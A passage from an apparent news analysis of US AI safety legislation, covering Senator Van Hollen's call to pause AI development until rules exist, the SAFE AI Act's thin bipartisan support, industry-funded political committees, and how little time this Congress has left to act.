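The scientists were the same in both years, and the attacks on them had, if anything, grown louder. But AI systems were behaving differently, and public opinion had changed in at least one party. In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, made an argument that does not depend on trusting Hinton. He said the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it had rules, mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, Common Dreams reported.

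The bills face mostly familiar obstacles. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and it has just one, as a politician might expect from YouGov's figures for conservatives. Any bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Industry opponents of strict rules also have money to spend on elections. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a group of political committees that started with more than $100 million. Andreessen had already published the cult charge at no cost, so his firm's backing of the committees suggests he did not think the charge was enough to stop regulation.

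Congress also has little time to act. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills that have not passed by then must be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, while Hinton told the senators they had a year.
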